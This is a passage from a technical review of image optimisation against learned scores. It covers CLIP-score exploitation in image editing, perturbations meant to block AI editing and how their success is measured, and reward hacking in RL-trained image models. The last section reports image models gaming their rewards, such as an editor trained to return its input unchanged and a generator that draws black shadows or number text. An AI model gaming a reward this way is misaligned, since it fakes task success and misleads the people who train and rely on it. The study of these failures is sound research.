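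People's judgments support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues had 30 volunteers rank four methods by how well they edited faces to meet unusual requests, such as elf ears. StyleGAN-NADA had an average rank of 2.35 and StyleCLIP 2.73, where 1 is best. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because StyleGAN-NADA also retrains the generator.

The directional loss divides by the length of $\Delta I$, so it controls which way the embedding moves but not how far. Yu and colleagues found that it tends to overdo edits. An edit meant to make eyebrows purple, for example, also coloured the surrounding areas. Their own loss adds a second target, the direction from the source picture to the target text, which helps limit the strength of the edit. It averaged 1.69 in the same rankings. Large changes of shape can also remain unfinished. After training from dogs to cats, StyleGAN-NADA's generator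 produced cats, dogs and many animals in between, and Gal and colleagues needed an additional network to steer it towards the cats. Editing only one photograph also removes a safeguard, because it is easier to raise the CLIP score without making the requested edit on one picture than on many at once.

### Averaging over altered copies

Liu and colleagues made the score itself harder to exploit. Their AugCLIP score is the average CLIP score over random alterations $I'$ of the picture:

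$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I)}\big[\, s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I')\,\big]$$

The alterations $\pi$ include shifts, changes of colour and size, and blanked-out patches. CLIP learned from pictures with such variations, so the average over the altered copies still reflects the content. As in NatADiff, averaging mostly cancels patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. If such a pattern's effects on the gradient were independent across copies, averaging over 32 copies would shrink them by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, and leave the part common to all copies unchanged.

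AugCLIP fixed the failures in both of Liu and colleagues' case studies, resisting the one-step attack on the photograph and producing the white cat. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest it should help because the evidence in their optimised pictures is spread over the whole image, and cropping or covering part of the picture weakens that evidence.

The method's results depend on which alterations are used. Yu and colleagues compared several and found that random crops had very little effect and could lead to unwanted edits, such as green eyes. Changes of perspective worked better, perhaps because CLIP has learned how objects look from different angles. Even with averaging, Liu and colleagues had to sample 10,000 starting codes, keep at most the best 15 and optimise a weighted mixture of them, because a search from a single start often got stuck.

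### Restricting the search to a generator's pictures

A trained generator seems to offer a simpler safeguard. If the optimiser can change only the latent code, every candidate is an image $g(\xi)$ that the generator can produce, which rules out most noise patterns. Gal and colleagues observe that such searches tend to stay near realistic images. They even use the global loss in one step of their own method, where they freeze the generator and run the search only to find which layers matter for an edit.

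The edit that left the dog a dog and the last row of the table of ten titles both show that this safeguard can fail. The search in that row ran in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's image decoder, which represents a picture of 338,688 values with 7,056 numbers. Using this smaller space lowered the scores from about 0.54 to about 0.33, but they still matched or beat the score of every artwork. This decoder is a weaker filter than a face generator because it can produce many pictures that don't look like anything in particular.

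TediGAN-B, which optimises StyleGAN's latent code for each picture, is the clearest case among face editors of a high score without the requested edit. In the 2023 comparison that tested the two losses, it scored 0.285 on the measure that combines CLIP score and pixel similarity, the highest of any method, but the requested attribute appeared in only 11.3% of its edits. When people ranked six methods for accuracy, with 6 as the best rank, TediGAN-B came last with an average of 1.8. StyleCLIP's optimiser came first for realism, at 4.6, but second to last for accuracy, because it often changed the photograph very little.

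A generator also excludes some pictures that the user wants. One trained only on photographs of dogs cannot produce a cat or a painting. StyleGAN-NADA retrains the generator to escape this limit, but this also removes the safeguard.

### Optimising all resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use no generator at all. They write the picture as a sum of layers with different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole image to one value per pixel, and optimise all the layers together:

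$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The program enlarges layer $P_r$ from $r$ by $r$ pixels to 224 by 224, and the tanh function keeps brightness values between 0 and 1. The finest layer alone could represent any picture, so the method doesn't exclude any of the noise patterns that would get a high CLIP score.

What changes is how quickly different patterns grow. Consider a simplified case in which each value of a coarse layer adds the same amount to a block of $m$ pixels. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score at pixel $i$ and $\eta$ the step size. In one step of gradient ascent, the finest layer changes pixel $i$ by $\eta g_i$, while the coarse layer changes every pixel in the block by

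$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i$$

This change is $\eta m g$, or $m$ times the change from the finest layer, if all the gradients in the block equal $g$, and zero if they alternate between $+g$ and $-g$. Each value in a 7 by 7 layer covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so broad areas of light and colour grow up to 1,024 times as fast through that layer as they would pixel by pixel, while fine static grows no faster. After the 100 steps that Fort and Whitaker use, the picture consists mostly of large shapes with detail on top. Natural photographs have a similar structure. In both, the power of a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its spatial frequency.

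Optimising the pixels directly produced the familiar noise. Averaging over altered copies and three CLIP models produced some structure, but not a coherent picture. Adding the layers let Fort and Whitaker generate recognisable volcanoes, city views and flags, and add snow or a distant volcano to an existing photograph. Neither the layers nor the altered copies, which are made with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise, are enough alone. A single CLIP model is enough, though some worked badly for no obvious reason.

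The evidence consists of example pictures, with no count of how often people recognise the subject. The repair also doesn't prevent misleadingly high scores that have nothing to do with fine patterns. CLIP gives a high score to a picture that contains the requested words as text, so Fort and Whitaker subtract a fraction of the score for "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage lettering. They also subtract a fraction of the score for "multiple exposure" to discourage combining several pictures in one. Someone has to notice each problem before they can add a correction like these.

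In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues applied the method to a different vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, and reported counts. They took the model's internal activations for a word such as "Jupiter", subtracted the average for 100 other words, and optimised a picture until its activations at the same layer pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, to say in one word what the picture showed, and told it the category, such as "animal".

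For pictures optimised at the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons, though there are only four seasons to guess from. When it was not given the category, it reliably recognised only the animals. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, and almost none of the pictures optimised at two of the middle layers. Wybitul and colleagues note that people would find many of the recognised pictures hard to identify, and that some contain written words instead of the thing itself. The layers therefore make meaningful pictures much more likely but do not guarantee them.

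### The model or the search?

The search method is partly to blame, since the same CLIP model yields noise with one method and a volcano with another. The model must contain much information about what volcanoes look like, but changing pixels one by one fails to bring it out. Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may result from searches that ignore the structure of natural images, rather than from a basic limit of such models, though they concede that they have no complete theory of why the layers work so well. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports the same contrast for an ordinary classifier. Changing pixels directly produced noisy, high-frequency artefacts, and the paper recommends representing the image in other ways during the search, such as by its frequencies.

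However, the scores for the ten titles suggest that the model is at least partly at fault. A meaningless picture scored 0.54, while the real artworks scored about 0.3. An optimiser that found still higher scores would move further from real pictures. The layers help because they bias the search towards one kind of solution, but they would be of little use if the search ran long enough to find the highest score, however the picture looked.

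Changing the model while keeping the search simple also helps. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) optimised random starting images to match a text. Ordinary CLIP mainly produced noise, whereas robustly trained versions produced clearly recognisable features of the subject. Ordinary CLIP could also produce meaningful pictures when the search averaged over altered copies of the image, but those from the robust versions were clearly better. The two explanations are compatible because ordinary CLIP gives high scores to both meaningful and meaningless pictures, and the search determines which kind is produced.

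### What has changed in current editors

Researchers kept using the CLIP losses after moving on from the generators they had designed them for. *DiffusionCLIP* (2021), an early editor built on a diffusion model, describes both the global and the directional version as ways to draw on CLIP's knowledge. Developers train most current editors on examples that pair a photograph and an instruction with the edited result, and these editors then work without optimising a CLIP score for each picture. They can still fail to follow an instruction or change the wrong thing, but not because they searched for a picture that exploits CLIP. If developers also train an editor to raise a learned score, a similar search takes place during training rather than for each picture.

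Direct optimisation is still widely used in art and design, according to *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026). A program starts from a blank canvas and adjusts it until CLIP scores it as a close match with the text. An artist who wants a striking image may not mind an odd result. The method in *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) also optimises against CLIP each time it turns a text into a picture, to avoid training a separate network for that step. Image search is vulnerable in a different way, because it ranks stored pictures by their similarity to a query. Freiberger and colleagues warn that a single optimised picture, once uploaded, could become the top result for many unrelated searches.

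CLIP is also still often used to grade edits, including those from editors that never optimised it. *Preserve or Modify?* (2024) tested whether directional CLIP similarity could measure edit quality in forced choices between two options. The measure scored 0.67 on a set of faces but 0.36 on another dataset, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scores are most likely to mislead when the same model guides the edit and grades it. The 2023 comparison of face editors had no separate attribute classifier for pictures of cats, so it used CLIP instead. TediGAN-B came first with 82.5%, although its cats were blurred and did not fit the descriptions.

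## Do perturbations meant to block AI editing stop the requested edit?

Perturbations meant to block AI editing usually change what the editor produces, but the requested edit often succeeds anyway. The best recent methods stop most edits if the person protecting the photograph has full access to the editor an abuser will use. Many published success rates overstate the protection because they count edits that would have failed even on an unprotected photograph.

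### What immunization methods optimise

Researchers usually compare new methods with PhotoGuard, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its *encoder attack* targets the network $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses a photograph into a latent before editing starts. The attack moves the latent of the protected photograph towards that of an uninformative picture $x_{\text{target}}$, such as a plain black one:

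$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x_0 + \delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert_2^2$$

PhotoGuard's *diffusion attack* moves the finished edit towards such a picture instead:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \lVert f_\theta(x_0 + \delta,\, c) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

This objective is closer to the intended effect, but optimizing it requires computing gradients through the denoising process. *SPIN* reports that the diffusion attack took 311 seconds per photograph and the encoder attack took 8.4 seconds.

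If an attack reached its target exactly, the editor would either start from a black picture or produce one, and no edit could succeed. When the perturbation must be small, the optimiser usually falls short of the target, and the editor can still use much of the photograph.

The more general aim, to move the edit away from that of the original photograph, needs no target picture. Dong and colleagues write it as

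$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}\big(f_\theta(x_0 + \delta,\, c),\ f_\theta(x_0,\, c)\big)$$

SPIN pursues this aim with less computation. It runs only the first denoising steps, branches into four slightly different continuations and predicts the finished latent of each in a single step. It then maximises the average distance between these predictions and the latent produced by editing the original image.

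Researchers also tend to grade protection by the same difference, counting a low PSNR or a high LPIPS distance between the two edits as good protection.

### Why a different picture can still be the requested edit

An instruction has many valid results, so a perturbation can change the edit without blocking it. The two protected portraits described earlier still showed witches after editing, although their PSNR values against the edit of the original were 14.50 and 21.32. Dong and colleagues found the same with "convert to watercolor", where the protected photographs still became watercolours, but different ones.

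Random noise is enough to produce a different edit. In SPIN's experiments, the original and the protected photograph went through the editor with the same instruction and random seed, so only the perturbation could cause a difference. On Stable Diffusion 3, random noise within the usual budget gave a PSNR of 20.78 and an LPIPS distance of 0.280 between the two edits. EditShield, a method that pushes the photograph's latent away from its original value, moved the edits only slightly further apart, with a PSNR of 19.88 and an LPIPS distance of 0.318. The witch's PSNR of 21.32 is therefore about what random noise would typically produce.

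### Counting the edits that fail

Dong and colleagues replaced the difference with a count. Their *Immunization Success Rate* is the share of edited pictures that either fail to match the instruction or are too damaged to use:

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluate each case, and the perturbation counts as successful only if both rate the edit as failed. On a sample of 150 cases, the AI judges agreed with human evaluators 74% of the time.

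The researchers tested 100 photographs and artworks on three editors. Each picture had one original instruction, which a method could use when computing its perturbation, and five unseen instructions. The table compares their method, SIFM (Synergistic Intermediate Feature Manipulation), with four to seven earlier methods, depending on the editor.

| Editor and instructions | LPIPS, earlier methods | Success rate, earlier methods | LPIPS, SIFM | Success rate, SIFM |
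|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 0.22–0.42 | 50–70% | 0.50 | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unseen | 0.28–0.49 | 26–54% | 0.50 | 65% |
| HQ-Edit, original | 0.59–0.64 | 84–92% | 0.67 | 97% |
| HQ-Edit, unseen | 0.63–0.65 | 45–69% | 0.66 | 71% |
| InstructPix2Pix, original | 0.31–0.45 | 48–75% | 0.45 | 83% |
| InstructPix2Pix, unseen | 0.37–0.44 | 36–55% | 0.46 | 68% |

Dong and colleagues illustrate the weakness of LPIPS with two earlier methods on InstructPix2Pix. MIST had a higher LPIPS than ACE (0.442 vs. 0.426) but a lower success rate (64% vs. 68%). The example is weak because the success rates differ by only four photographs out of 100.

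PhotoGuard's encoder attack provides better evidence because it doesn't use the instruction, so only the requested edit changes between the original and unseen instructions. On all three editors, the edits of protected photographs differed more from the reference under the unseen instructions, yet the success rate fell, from 63% to 54% on Stable Diffusion 3, from 84% to 62% on HQ-Edit and from 75% to 51% on InstructPix2Pix. EditShield had an LPIPS of 0.63 on HQ-Edit under unseen instructions, but the editor still made more than half of the requested edits.

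The comparison in SPIN includes an even larger mismatch between LPIPS and success rate. On Stable Diffusion 3, MIST had an LPIPS of 0.525, far above the encoder attack's 0.325, but the lowest success rate of all ten methods, at 56%. SPIN's perturbations had the highest LPIPS, 0.673, and the highest success rate, 90%. Maximising the difference can therefore work when the difference is large enough to break the picture, but a moderately large difference is weak evidence that the edit failed.

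SIFM itself still uses a difference, though not as its only objective. Let $\phi_t$ be the average activations of several layers in the editor's noise-predicting network at timestep $t$. SIFM minimises

$$\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \Big[\, \lVert \phi_t(x_0 + \delta, c) \rVert_1 \;-\; \lambda\, \text{Dist}\big(\phi_t(x_0 + \delta, c),\ \phi_t(x_0, c)\big) \Big]$$

The first term shrinks the activations, which removes information the editor needs to draw a coherent picture. The distance term pushes the activations away from their values for the original photograph. On Stable Diffusion 3, maximising the distance alone gave a success rate of 66%, shrinking the activations alone gave 73%, and doing both gave 79%. Shrinking alone also made the edits differ more from the reference than maximising the distance alone did (LPIPS 0.49 vs. 0.44), although the shrinking term doesn't involve the reference.

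With 100 photographs, each of these rates has a standard error of four or five percentage points. Dong and colleagues also tried seven values of $\lambda$, from 0.001 to 1,000, and the success rate varied between 70% and 79% with no clear trend. They kept the best value, so the gain from combining the two terms may be smaller than six points. The order of the three results still suggests that damaging the picture is at least as effective as steering it away from the original edit. The success rate counts both damaged pictures and intact ones that miss the instruction, so it does not show how often the requested change was absent.

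### Edits that would have failed anyway

Editors also fail on unprotected photographs, and the Immunization Success Rate counts such failures as protection. Neither SPIN nor Dong and colleagues report the rate for unprotected photographs. SPIN also tells its AI judges that the edited picture came from a protected photograph, which may lead the judges to expect a failure.

The missing failure rate for unprotected photographs could be high. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested such photographs on two recent editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. An AI judge rated 17% to 51% of the edits as failures, depending on the editor and the set of instructions. This definition of failure is broader than Dong and colleagues' because it also counts edits that lose the person or object in the source photograph. But an older editor such as InstructPix2Pix may well fail more often.

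Suppose a share $b$ of edits fails without protection and a share $p$ fails with it. If the perturbation never rescues an edit that would otherwise have failed, the share of working edits that it stops is

$$\frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

In Dong and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3 with unseen instructions, only 26% of edits failed under EditShield, the weakest method, so $b$, the share that would have failed without protection, can be at most about 26%. Under SIFM, 65% failed, so it stopped at least (0.65 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 53%, of the edits that would otherwise have worked. The same calculation gives at least 50% on InstructPix2Pix and 47% on HQ-Edit. SIFM therefore does stop edits, though possibly a good deal fewer than its success rates suggest. The same figures are compatible with EditShield giving no protection at all.

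Success rates from different experiments are also hard to compare without a control. On InstructPix2Pix with unseen instructions, EditShield succeeded 36% of the time in Dong and colleagues' test and 79% in SPIN's, while PhotoGuard's encoder attack succeeded 51% and 82% of the time, respectively. The two tests used different photographs, instructions and AI judges, and an unprotected baseline would have shown how much of the gap came from those choices.

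### Can protection make an edit follow the prompt more closely?

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals. They made the edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how well each result matched its prompt using CLIP-S, a modified CLIP score, and PAC-S++, a score from a similar model with additional training.

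To test PhotoGuard, they wrote two new prompts for each captioned photograph, one close to the caption and one distant from it. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the distant one described two cats on a couch. In separate tests, they changed the style of photographs and artworks. They had treated the artworks with Glaze and Mist, two methods meant to stop the imitation of art.

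| Protection and task | Matched the prompt at least as well, by CLIP-S | By PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, distant prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for a photograph | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, new style for an artwork | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, new style for an artwork | 54% | 57% |

If protection had no effect on the match, about half of the protected photographs would do at least as well as the originals. So 54% is close to no effect, while 78% suggests that PhotoGuard strengthened the new style. None of the figures suggests that protection stopped the editor from following the prompt.

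Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise. A diffusion editor tends to keep clean areas and replace noisy ones with new content that follows the prompt. A protected photograph has a noisier latent throughout the process, so the prompt determines more of the result. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise that had a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps. The average match with the prompt again rose for both kinds of prompt and by both measures.

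The check shows that the effect does not require a carefully designed perturbation. It does not establish how the noise acts, because the researchers did not measure whether the noisier parts of a latent were the ones that gained new content. The noise might also hide some of the photograph, so that the editor relies more on the text. Tang and colleagues regard an abuser as successful if the result follows the prompt and shares some content with the source, but their scores measure only the match with the prompt. An editor could match "two cats on a couch" perfectly by drawing the picture from the prompt alone, without keeping anything from the photograph of the girl.

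Scores of this kind are also unreliable here, according to Dong and colleagues. In their example, when the description included a crown, an unedited portrait got a higher CLIP score than an edited version in which the person wore one. With close prompts, a failed edit that leaves most of the photograph unchanged could therefore score well. Averaging over thousands of photographs reduces random errors but not this kind of bias. The evidence is most convincing for style changes, because the researchers' example pictures also show stronger Cubist and Fauvist features after protection.

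### When the edit loses the photograph

Some methods aim to make the editor lose the original content, whether or not the result matches the prompt. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a single perturbation that anyone can add to any photograph. It is meant to make the editor treat the photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger.

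Their losses work on the editor's cross-attention, the operation through which the text influences the picture. Let $A_\ell(x, t)$ be the output of cross-attention layer $\ell$ for picture $x$ and text $t$. The method minimises the sum of two losses over 10,000 training pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}} = \sum_\ell \lVert A_\ell(x + \delta,\, t_{\text{tar}}) - A_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},\, t_{\text{tar}}) \rVert_2^2$$

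$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_\ell \lVert A_\ell(x + \delta,\, t) - A_\ell(x,\, t) \rVert_2^2$$

The injection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$ makes the protected picture resemble the tiger picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ when the text $t_{\text{tar}}$ mentions a tiger. The suppression loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ weakens the link between the picture and its own caption $t$.

The injected content reaches the editor. When Lee and colleagues edited protected pictures with an empty prompt, the results resembled the target, while other protection methods mainly produced distortions. With ordinary prompts, editing a picture of a bus produced an unrelated human figure. Edits of a man, a cow and a deer followed their prompts but looked little like the original pictures.

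To measure how much of the source remains, Lee and colleagues compared the CLIP embeddings of the source and the edited picture. The average similarity was 0.744 without protection and 0.673 with the universal perturbation. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack lowered it slightly more, to 0.662, but it used a budget of 16 brightness steps instead of 10 and had to be optimised separately for each picture.

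Twenty people ranked protection methods on 20 pictures by how well each had disrupted the intended edit, with 5 as the best rank. The universal perturbation averaged 3.86 with a budget of 10 steps and 4.20 with 16. PhotoGuard's two attacks and a third method averaged between 2.23 and 2.49. This is good evidence that people found the universal perturbation more disruptive than the other methods. But the ranking did not include unprotected pictures, and a method can rank first even when the requested edit has succeeded.

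In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) report a much larger effect, using a measure they call semantic similarity. It compares the edited picture with the original, using a face-recognition network for faces, a style network for artworks and a general image network for objects. Despite its name, the measure does not take the edit instruction into account. A low value means the result no longer resembles the source in that respect.

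| Protection | Similarity to the original before editing | Average similarity after one edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| MIST | 0.901 | 0.469 |
| SDST | 0.909 | 0.459 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.900 | 0.453 |
| AdvDM | 0.872 | 0.270 |

The unprotected row shows how much the edits alone change the pictures. Protection lowered the similarity by another 0.26 to 0.46, so the edited pictures retained much less of the source. This loss protects the person in a photograph if it makes their face unrecognisable. But if the instruction was to change an artwork's style and the original style was lost, the protection may have helped the edit.

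PREEMPT's findings are therefore compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote PREEMPT. A perturbation can hide part of the photograph, so the edited image keeps less of the source and follows the text more closely. That is of little use to someone who wants to place a particular person in a compromising scene, but it can serve someone who only wants a picture that fits the prompt.

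PREEMPT also follows photographs through series of up to four edits. Its Protection Survival Ratio is the similarity after each edit divided by the similarity before editing. PREEMPT interprets a falling ratio as protection wearing off, but its table treats lower similarity as better protection, so its conclusions here need more care. After one edit, the ratio is 0.453 / 0.900, or 0.50, for PhotoGuard and 0.31 for AdvDM, the most effective method in the table. Unprotected photographs would have a ratio of 0.73, so they would score best on this measure. Comparing protected and unprotected photographs directly is more informative, and the protected ones remained less similar to their originals throughout the series.

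### Tests that require both the request and the source

Grebe and colleagues count an edit as successful only if it carries out the instruction, preserves the source's content or identity, and looks convincing. They tested both editors on four sets of 150 to 300 cases. Some instructions were to change an existing scene, and others were to move a person or object into a new one. The table shows the share of edits that human raters judged successful.

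| Protection | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66–89% | 59–86% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder attack) | 7–18% | 41–73% |
| EditShield | 6–20% | 23–47% |
| DeContext | 35–51% | 17–35% |
| VETO | 1–7% | 13–22% |

Compared with these baselines, every method prevented some edits, but how many depended heavily on the editing model. On FLUX.2, PhotoGuard stopped most edits that would otherwise have worked. On FIBO-Edit, the share of successful edits in one set fell only from 80% to 73%, even though PhotoGuard used a budget of 32 brightness steps, enough to damage the photograph visibly.

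VETO does not maximise the difference from a reference edit. In both editors, the parts of the new picture draw details from the source photograph through attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine how much part $i$ takes from part $j$. VETO spreads these weights out by maximising their entropy between the source and the new picture, in both directions:

$$-\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

The editor then has difficulty picking out the details it needs. The calculation requires no instruction, so it cannot overfit to a particular request. DeContext instead reduces the total attention from the new picture to the source. When Grebe and colleagues replaced their own method's objective with one of this kind, the share of edits that an AI model judged successful rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit. They suggest that the little attention that remains can still focus on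 the most informative parts of the photograph. Low total attention is therefore another proxy objective that an optimiser can meet without stopping the edit.

Grebe and colleagues chose the budget for each method from results on the same test cases, which may make every method look slightly better than it is. They also computed each perturbation with full access to the editor, which people who share photographs rarely have for commercial editors. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested PhotoGuard's perturbations on editors from three companies. They blocked 7.4% of edits on GPT-Image, 10.8% on Gemini and 2.0% on Grok, according to an AI judge. MIRAGE's own perturbations make a harmless photograph trigger the company's moderation system, so the service refuses to edit it. These blocked between 88.5% and 100% of edits on the three services, but they cannot protect a photograph from anyone using an editor without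 moderation.

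## What do image models learn when they are trained to raise a learned score?

Image models trained to raise a learned score pick up visible habits that raise it, and some defeat the purpose of the training. One image-editing model learned to return the user's photograph almost unchanged, and one generator learned to draw objects as black shadows. Other models with similar training improved on separate benchmarks, but their pictures also had new flaws. The outcome often depends on how the training combines several scores into one.

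### From one picture to a whole model

Most of the methods described so far alter one picture and leave every network fixed. Reinforcement learning alters the generator or editor itself. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward of the pictures that the model produces:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c,\, x_T}\big[\, r(x_0(x_T, c; \theta),\, c)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $r$ is the reward, which usually comes from a network trained on human ratings or from an AI judge. A shortcut that raises the reward becomes part of the model and affects everyone who uses it later. As with StyleGAN-NADA, a faint pattern would have to raise the reward for many pictures at once, which makes it harder to find, but a change that works for most prompts, such as stronger colours, is still easy to learn.

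When a reward is differentiable, training can pass its gradient back through the denoising steps to update the image model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. This raised the score more than 200 times faster than a method that did not use the gradient. On 45 prompts naming common animals, the pictures improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. The beauty score does not depend on the prompt, so nothing in the objective rewarded variety.

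The slower method was DDPO, short for denoising diffusion policy optimization, which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It needs only the score of each finished picture. Because each denoising step is a random draw from a normal distribution, a program can compute exactly how probable that step was. DDPO then makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable, using the gradient

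$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

The reward can be anything that returns a number, even the size of the compressed image file. To reward pictures for matching their prompts, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each picture, and then measured how well the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model drew text naming the number instead of drawing that many animals. A description that repeats this text matches the prompt even if the count is wrong.

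Many later methods score each picture relative to others. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, combine DDPO's formulation with group-relative scoring, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains. The model makes several pictures for the same prompt, and each picture's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward $\mu$, measured in standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

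Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely. A shortcut with a mediocre reward can therefore become more common if the genuine attempts at the prompt in its group score even lower.

### An editor that learned to return its input

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open editor that was already good at following instructions. Their reward model gave each edit two ratings from 1 to 5. Execution measured how well the edit carried out the instruction, and consistency measured how well it preserved everything else. The program rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and the first version of the reward simply averaged them:

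$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.5 \cdot \text{execution} + 0.5 \cdot \text{consistency}$$

The editor ended up returning pictures nearly identical to its input. On GEdit-Bench, which rates edits out of 10, its score for instruction following fell from 8.15 to 0.94. Its score for perceptual quality rose from 7.86 to 8.71, so someone who tracked only that score would have thought the training was working. Quality presumably rose because an untouched photograph has none of the flaws that editing introduces.

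A little arithmetic shows how copying can get the highest score. The last column uses the formula the researchers eventually adopted, execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency).

| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weak edit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Good edit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

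With equal weights, copying the input scores higher than the weak edit but lower than the good edit, so the table alone doesn't explain why a capable editor stopped editing. Zhao and colleagues say the editor stopped because consistency is much easier to raise than execution. A gain of 0.1 in either rating raises the score by the same amount, so the editor could keep improving its score by changing the photograph a little less each time. Once its edits were weak enough, copying the input scored even higher.

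Raising the weight of execution to 0.6 reduced the problem without removing it. Copying then earns 0.4, and an edit scores higher only if its execution score is more than two-thirds of the consistency it loses. The trained editor scored 6.78 for instruction following, still well below the untrained one.

The product formula changes how much each rating affects the reward. For an edit rated 0.8 on both execution and consistency, a small gain in execution raises the reward nearly three times as much as the same gain in consistency (0.92 against 0.32 per unit). As execution approaches zero, extra consistency adds almost nothing to the reward.

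| Reward | Instruction following | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 for execution, 0.4 for consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| Product formula | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The product formula prevented the collapse and made the editor somewhat better than before training. Most of the improvement was in perceptual quality, and instruction following rose by only 0.1. On a second benchmark, ImgEdit, the overall score rose from 4.35 to 4.42.

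The formula also mattered far more than the choice of reward model. All three trained editors in the table used the same specialised reward model, but their overall scores ranged from 1.06 to 7.84. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with general-purpose models, the editor trained with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.69 and the one trained with Qwen3-VL-32B scored 7.65. An accurate reward model did not help when the formula rewarded the wrong behaviour. The ratings of the copied photographs may have been correct, because a copy is perfectly consistent with its source.

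The product formula, too, fails to distinguish some kinds of error. An edit that carries out the instruction fully but ruins the rest of the photograph scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, the same as an edit that has an execution score of 0.6 and preserves everything else perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a text-to-image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at first rewarding only how well each picture followed its prompt. Long, detailed prompts caused no trouble. For short prompts that just named an object, the generator tended to draw the object's black shadow, which satisfied the text but looked nothing like a proper picture of the object. They again fixed this by using a product as the reward, instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality). A picture rated 1 for instruction following and 0 for quality earns 1 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second. A picture rated 0.8 on both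 earns 0.8 and 0.70, so the second reward reverses their order.

The final generator scored 0.77 on GenEval, a benchmark of mostly short prompts, up from 0.52 before training. The comparison of reward formulas covers only editing, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the quality term.

### Each reward brings its own habits

Hong and colleagues trained one generator, Janus-Pro, separately on several common rewards. HPS, the Human Preference Score, is a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices between pictures. Grounding DINO is an object detector that rewards a picture when it detects the requested objects. ORM is a multimodal language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked all the rewards throughout, along with several measures that no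 run optimised.

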